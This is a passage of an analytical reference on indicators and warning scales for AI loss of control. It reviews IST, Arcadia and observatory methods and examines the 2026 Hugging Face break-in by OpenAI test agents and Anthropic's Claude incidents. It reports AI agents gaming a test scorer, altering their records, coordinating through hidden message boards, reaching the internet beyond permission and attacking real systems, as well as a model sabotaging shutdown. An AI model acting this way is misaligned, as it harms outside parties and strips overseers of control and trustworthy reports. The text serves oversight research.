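| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotages a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials and continues its task |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | An agent gives itself administrator rights on a company's servers |
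| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | A game-playing program always found the coin at the right-hand end in training, so it runs to the right even when the coin is elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour in use | A chatbot adjusted to please its users becomes less truthful with each update |

Automated AI research, which forecasters watch closely, has no separate entry. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat an AI system that redesigns itself as a possible future form of drift.

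### The warning levels

IST also proposed a colour-coded scale, based partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON scale of readiness.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in deployed systems |
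| 3, high | Several incidents that show a consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; or signs that were once sporadic becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
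| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has pursued its own goals successfully, with effects spreading to connected systems or critical infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied when they wrote, calling the question beyond the scope of their research. They also named three limits to the approach. AI may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen. The systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. AI also works faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem once someone notices it.

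The criteria are hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. By IST's account, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tagged this case with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore involved three indicators as well as concealment and measurable harm, all of which appear under Level 4. If any one of these is enough, the world had reached Level 4 before IST published the scale. If Level 4 requires all of its criteria to be met, such incidents must also be widespread.

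The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) seems to have settled on the stricter reading. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places that summer's break-ins by AI agents at Level 2, although it finds three indicators in one British case. Verma, one of the scale's creators, gave a different test in IST's *Q&A* (2026), saying that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. That test is sensible, and it would put the database case lower because the deletion was reversible, but IST did not include it in the criteria for Level 4.

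The scale also sets no time limit on observations, so its level cannot fall once researchers have observed a behaviour. Britain, by contrast, can lower its terrorism level when a danger passes. Level 0 was already out of reach when IST published the scale. The KGB's catalogue had a similar fault.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grades loss of control by its consequences instead. It considers how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard the event is to stop. It calls minor events "deviations", severe but containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and the worst and most permanent ones "strict" loss of control. These grades are clearer than IST's, but they are of little use as a warning because nobody can assign them until the harm has started.

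### Comparing the list with a military one

None of IST's indicators is clearly a necessary step of the kind Patton wanted. People could lose control of an AI system that had never deceived anyone if they came to depend on it and stopped checking its work. Another system might mislead its users for years and remain easy to switch off. Analysts could therefore take little reassurance from seeing none of the indicators, and even seeing all of them would not necessarily mean that anything worse was coming.

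Unauthorized resource acquisition is the indicator closest to a necessary step, since a system operating outside anyone's control would probably need computers or access that nobody had granted it. IST's evidence was weakest for this indicator. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that all seven indicators had appeared, but they applied this label to none of their eleven sets of observations. GPT-4's use of a hired worker arguably fits it. By August, IST was applying the label to all three groups of incidents it analysed that summer.

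One defence of the design is that nobody knows which steps are necessary, and Patton's colleagues were less sure which of theirs were necessary than his definition suggests. Tkeshelashvili argues in the Q&A that people will lose control gradually. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and later act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. If so, the listed behaviours are early symptoms of losing control and deserve attention even if they aren't necessary steps, just as doctors take a symptom seriously even when the disease can occur without it. But the sequence is still a hypothesis, because nobody has watched a system go through all of it.

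The indicators also overlap. IST defines self-preservation to include concealing errors, deception to include leaving out key information, and scheming to include inventing justifications afterwards. A coding agent that covers up one mistake could meet all three. Counting that one incident as three warnings repeats the error of treating every troop movement in a single exercise as independent evidence of war.

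Overlap does little harm when people use the labels only to sort reports. A security engineer looking for stolen permissions and a psychologist looking for manipulation may file the same incident under different labels, and the incident is less likely to be missed when categories overlap. Overlap causes trouble under the rule that three indicators in one case point to Level 4. IST could drop that rule and keep the labels.

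IST counts as indications both real incidents and behaviour that researchers produce in a laboratory, sometimes in situations designed to encourage it. The laboratory evidence shows what a model can do under pressure, which is closer to a capability than to an indication in the military sense. However, the model tested is often the same one that the public uses. American analysts could not put the Soviet general staff through a staged crisis and watch its response, though they would have found this very valuable.

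The scale partly separates the two kinds of evidence by reserving Level 1 for research. But several research findings on the same indicator are enough for Level 2, even without an incident in a deployed system. On IST's own evidence, scheming met that criterion in February, because three of the four cases came from experiments.

The hardest problem is that no one has yet lost control of an AI system in IST's sense, so nobody can calculate the diagnostic value of any sign. Researchers can estimate how often a sign appears in systems that stay under control, because every model retired without disaster is a case, but not how often it appears before control is lost. The first estimate still puts an upper limit on a sign's diagnostic value. If 80 per cent of harmless systems show some form of deception, seeing it can multiply the odds that a system is dangerous by at most 1.25, even if every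 dangerous system shows it too. The limit is higher for rarer and more extreme behaviour, which is a good reason for IST to check at its higher levels whether signs are becoming more frequent and sophisticated.

The Americans who wrote lists for a Soviet nuclear attack had no past case either, but they could reason from facts such as the range of a bomber. IST has no comparable knowledge of how an AI system would escape control. Verma's more modest stated aim is to help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and ask the right questions. A list can do that without precise likelihood ratios, since asking a question takes little effort. It would help more if each level came with a planned response, as in the RAND method for cyber attack, but IST left practical measures to later publications.

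### What an escaped system would leave behind

Another way to build a list is to ask what a runaway AI system would need and what traces it would leave. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Signals in the Noise* for Arcadia Impact, which runs research programmes on AI governance. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons proliferation and human rights investigation, and promised them anonymity.

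They worked with two scenarios. In one, an AI agent escapes from the system where it was running and acquires resources for itself, which current models have not been fully shown to do. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond its intended role, which requires no new ability. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine fault to fix, and it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

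The study identifies 12 traces and rates each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users that show defiant or manipulative behaviour | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large AI models | Medium | High |
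| Plausible explanations that hide the extent of an agent's activity | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system | Low, or high with regulators' powers | High |
| Budgets, purchases and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Leaked keys and unusual activity in public code collections | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
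| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up their infrastructure, such as favourite web domains | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

The clearest evidence of an escape is a system making connections or copies of itself elsewhere, but this is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to see. American agencies had the same trouble with Soviet preparations in 1961.

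Bollinger and colleagues have the most confidence in network traffic. The most capable models run on specialized computers that a few cloud companies own, so an agent that relies on such a model must send every step of its reasoning through one of these companies. Of everything on the AI lists, this comes closest to Patton's necessary step. But an agent could avoid it by running a downloadable model on its own machine, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move to local computers. The cloud companies also hold the traffic records. The researchers say that outsiders can monitor this trace without privileged access, but elsewhere they exclude intercepting the companies' traffic from their method. In practice, someone would probably have to persuade or compel the companies to share what they see.

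The ratings are expert judgements, like the scores that five specialists gave Soviet war signs in 1963. Nobody compared runaway agents with ordinary ones, and ordinary agents often do more than a task requires. The top rating for published conversations should also be read with some caution, because the researcher who led the main project collecting them advised the study.

Bollinger and colleagues think the analogy with human adversaries fails in three areas: goals and context; speed, scale and attribution; and interpretability, or how well people can understand what happens inside a model. In 1968, Western analysts knew whose army was massing and argued only about what its leaders wanted. With a runaway agent, investigators might not know which model was acting, who had started it or whether it had a stable aim. Many copies could also act before anyone had read the first report.

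The interviews raised a different problem that the military lists never had to cover. As agents prove useful, people check their work less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Analysts would then have to watch the operators as well as the machine. By the study's own account, open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed case. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control was falling behind AI's capabilities.

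### Counting what users report

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects published conversations. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts.

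A cheap AI model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A post passed if it scored at least 5, meaning that scheming was a more plausible explanation than anything mundane, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. The 895 posts that passed described 698 separate incidents.

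Most of these were at the low end, and the researchers found nothing catastrophic. The scorer gave 516 incidents a 5, 152 a 6, 29 a 7 and only one an 8. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package.

They checked the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate that would have a large effect. If Claude wrongly accepted only one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes.

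The trend is more informative than the total. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so an increase in complaints alone doesn't explain the rise in incidents. Greater use of AI agents might explain it. If people gave agents five times as much work in March as in October, the number of incidents per task would have stayed about the same. The researchers had no data on how much people used agents.

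The count kept rising, from 158 incidents in June to 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives 1,664 for the year so far. The first of the summer's break-ins became public in July, which may have made users quicker to notice odd behaviour and post about it.

According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. The companies' records could also show how many tasks agents completed without trouble, which would let analysts calculate an incident rate. Even without a rate, a monthly count made the same way each time gives analysts some idea of what is normal. One question on IST's scale is whether incidents are becoming more frequent, and the observatory is one of the few sources that could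 help answer it.

### Scoring a model before anything happens

In November, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how risky a particular model is before people start using it, which an incident count cannot show. Their paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrows from criminology the idea that harm usually requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control, all at the same time. It divides these three factors into 13 aspects and measures them with 29 tasks.

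| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, telling users what they want to hear | Offer missions that put the model's own survival at risk and record how often it refuses |
| Harm-enabling capability | Working independently, cyber attack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ask the model to repair real software faults |
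| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Have the model explain a suspicious action and see whether a monitor accepts the excuse |

Each aspect gets a score between 0 and 1. The researchers average the aspects within each factor to get M for motive, C for capability and E for evasion, then multiply:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

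This deals with overlap better than IST's counting rule. Several signs of bad motive raise only one average, and a model that cannot evade monitoring scores zero however bad its motives are. But averaging can hide an extreme score. A model with the maximum score for self-preservation and zero for the other four motives would get only 0.2 for M.

The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These low scores offer little reassurance, because each is the product of three fractions. A model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125. No one knows what score would be dangerous.

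To test whether the scores predicted failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 versions of each. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful action and the AI model monitoring it did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The scores were worse at predicting which scenarios a model would fail, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios.

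The scenarios also made failure easier to predict than it would be in ordinary use. In one, the agent had standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of some malicious software before deleting the original, so the failure rate partly measures obedience to harmful instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the framework only on simulations and that more realistic simulations are needed. The models tested were about a year behind the leading ones by the time the results appeared.

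The detailed scores may be more useful than the total. Most models were good at recognizing their situation, including whether anyone was monitoring them, averaging 0.71. They scored much lower for hiding their abilities (0.18) and for sabotaging the monitor (0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of its situation but seldom acted on that awareness, while Gemini 3 Pro acted on it much more often. IST's list would be more precise if it also separated awareness from action.

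The researchers also retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the three motives where it scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which tricks that model used most brought the rate down to 22 per cent.

### Behaviour under test

Huang and colleagues' scores, like most of the laboratory evidence behind IST's list, are useful only if models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. Models may behave differently in tests because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give this as one reason for collecting incidents from everyday use.

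Suppose a hypothetical test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. A pass then reduces the odds that a model is dangerous to one-ninth of what they were before the test. If dangerous models detect the test half the time and always behave perfectly when they do, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and a pass reduces the odds only to about three-fifths.

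A military adversary creates the same difficulty when it learns what the watchers are looking for and hides it. A model can create it without planning to deceive anyone, if its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that resemble tests. Similarly, the Soviet exercises before 1968 may have misled analysts unintentionally.

Researchers have one advantage over Cold War analysts, who could not rerun the summer of 1968 to see how the Soviet army would act unobserved. They can run the same model thousands of times, with and without signs of a test, and compare the results. Huang and colleagues asked about hazardous subjects twice, once after telling the model that it was being evaluated and once after telling it that it was in unmonitored use. A gap between the two sets of answers suggests that the model is holding back. If there is no gap, the result is harder to interpret, because the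 model may have recognized both versions as tests.

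## The AI incidents of 2026 measured against the lists

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and by September had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

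### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. It had left off some of the safeguards it applies to released models so that it could measure the full ability of the models it was testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, where they saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

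Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR found that most of the agents hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the test's automated scorer worked. Early reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records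 of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR describes one agent that refused. At most six considered telling a person, and none did. At least 96 agents altered parts of their own records in small trials, but they did so to fool the scorer and seldom thought about hiding anything from people.

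The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and had little time to check its classifications. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI also chose the period to study and agreed the questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

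### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, then published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

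In all four incidents, the tester told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a flag from an invented target. A mistake in the set-up had left Claude with internet access.

| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation |
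| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the invented target's name, and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Thought it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

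In July Anthropic described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence to suit what it was already doing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier context, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Western analysts made a similar mistake in 1968, when they took each Soviet troop movement as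 part of an exercise. An experimental monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning also accepted its explanation that the systems weren't real, and would have missed the incident.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond the task. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it has given METR access to investigate independently.

Unlike the counts of complaints on social media, Anthropic's figures also give a rough incident rate. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in its first search, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 50,000 similar tests should expect about two break-ins. The rate was probably higher among tests with a working internet connection, since the search included any test that might have had one. It was also much higher among the agents on OpenAI's message board,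 so a low average rate can hide a high rate among agents that influence one another.

### Grading the incidents

IST gave the summer's break-ins a single grade, Level 2. The grades below are this reference's own, with the criteria applied separately to the Hugging Face break-in and the Mythos 5 incident.

Several criteria depend on how many of the seven indicators a case shows. The Hugging Face agents clearly acquired unauthorized resources. They also meet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which includes coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control. Deception and scheming are arguable. Some agents gave harmful submissions innocent-sounding labels, but most of the faking was aimed at the scorer rather than people. Goal misgeneralization is also arguable, since OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during training and that the training had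 reinforced it. Self-preservation fits poorly, because some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. The case shows two indicators clearly and perhaps five in all.

Mythos 5 clearly acquired unauthorized resources. It also published a harmful package for others to install, which may have been deception, and pursued the flag far outside the exercise, which may have been goal misgeneralization.

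| Level | Criterion | Hugging Face | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| 2 | Isolated incident in a deployed system | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| 3 | Two or more indicators together | Met | Arguable |
| 3 | Signs more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated than before | Met | Arguable |
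| 4 | Widespread incidents in deployed systems | Not met | Not met |
| 4 | Three or more indicators in one case | Arguable | Arguable |
| 4 | Strategic concealment | Arguable | Not met |
| 4 | Measurable harm | Met | Met |
| 4 | Acts outside intended limits and undermines safety mechanisms | Met | Arguable |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Not met | Not met |
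| 5 | Pursues its own goals successfully, with effects spreading across connected systems | Arguable | Arguable |

Some of these entries are clear from the facts. Both cases caused measurable harm to outsiders, but not at scale. The agents at Hugging Face worked together in a way not seen in any earlier case on IST's list.

The wording leaves open the more basic question of whether an incident during a test counts as deployment. Level 1 covers behaviour seen "exclusively in research environments or controlled evaluations". OpenAI was testing the agents, and most of them ran on a model it never meant to release, so the break-in could belong at Level 1. But Level 1 also excludes behaviour in "real-world use cases", and Hugging Face's systems were real. It makes sense to treat tests more leniently when they can't hurt anyone outside. But once the agents had left the test environment, nobody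 was controlling the evaluation, so both cases should count as real incidents.

If meeting any one criterion is enough for a level, the measurable harm puts both cases at Level 4. The Hugging Face break-in might reach Level 5, the emergency level, because the agents acted on their own and moved from one company's systems into another's. That grade would be absurd for an event that the two companies ended by cancelling credentials and stopping a test. Both cases fall below Level 4 by Verma's test of whether people can still reverse what has happened.

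On this reading, the Hugging Face break-in is Level 3 and the Mythos 5 incident is Level 2. IST's overall grade of Level 2 fits a few isolated incidents, but by September four developers had confirmed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. That looks more like the consistent pattern that Level 3 describes.

Neither case was loss of control in the strictest sense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But it includes unplanned coordination among many agents as one way loss of control could happen by accident, and the Hugging Face break-in was a small example of such coordination.

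### Who was watching

IST had named unauthorized resource acquisition and coordination between AI systems five months before the Hugging Face break-in. IST's list had no entry for the faults Anthropic found. A model can recklessly pursue its task without having a hidden goal, resisting shutdown or deceiving anyone. Anthropic had described milder cases of both faults in the documents it publishes with its models, but its tests before release had not found anything this serious.

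OpenAI had several indications before the break-in, as its technical report and timeline show.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents using an internal service as a message board | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
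| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

As in Korea in 1950, people had the evidence weeks beforehand, but it did not change the plan. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff on call in June knew about the message board but had to decide how much it mattered. They would not have had to decide if a rule written in advance had barred agents in separate tests from communicating. The rule could have been strict, because a false alarm would only have paused a test.

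Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

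Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the event "an unprecedented incident". It was unprecedented in scale, but a Claude model had already broken into real systems in January, the month before IST published its list. Anthropic did not discover this for about seven months, and began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What followed

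Some responses were clearly tied to the incidents. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, delayed its most advanced training runs and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. Anthropic added tests for the faults it had found and set stricter requirements for the outside companies that test its models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

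The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was less directly linked to the break-in. OpenAI dropped the planned October release because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements after the break-in, and the model might have passed under the old ones. But OpenAI also attributed its stronger safeguards partly to the coming model's abilities, so it might have raised its standards even without the break-in.

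Calls to slow down had begun before anyone knew of the incidents. Anthropic had argued for a temporary global pause in early June, according to The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The letter was mainly about AI that does AI research, not about break-ins, though its timing suggests a connection to the disclosure.

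In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic's assessment of its incidents, published the same month, cites the difficulty of testing models reliably as one reason to support pacing. The incidents gave a concrete example to people who already wanted a slowdown, but probably weren't their original reason for wanting it.

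### A warning shot or a security failure

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The former head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, made a similar argument in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), comparing the incidents with the signs that officials failed to put together before 11 September 2001. The article proposes that AI companies and intelligence officials meet in a weekly council to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signs and decide what to do if it were true. The council would resemble the Watch Committee of the 1950s, with the important addition that a single senior White House official would receive each assessment and be accountable for what happened next.

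Others saw ordinary security failures. Leah Siskind, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued in The National Interest that people had made every decision that allowed the break-in. They had reduced the safeguards, designed the test environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Ross McKerchar took a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, and called the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, and said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that its announcement was public relations first and an apology second.

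Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but poor isolation doesn't explain why models behave differently when given the same opportunity. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

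Siskind's argument about human choices also applies to training. OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for cheating, and unauthorized communication between them had become more common during one of the model's training runs. People can therefore be responsible for an incident that also reveals something dangerous about the model.

People who see the incidents as security failures will check internet connections, credentials and the limits of the test environment, while people who see them as warning shots will study how the models reason and behave. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the danger, but checking the internet connection before the test could have prevented the incident. At OpenAI, responders found and repaired a security breach on 5 July, and the agents had a new message board running three days later.
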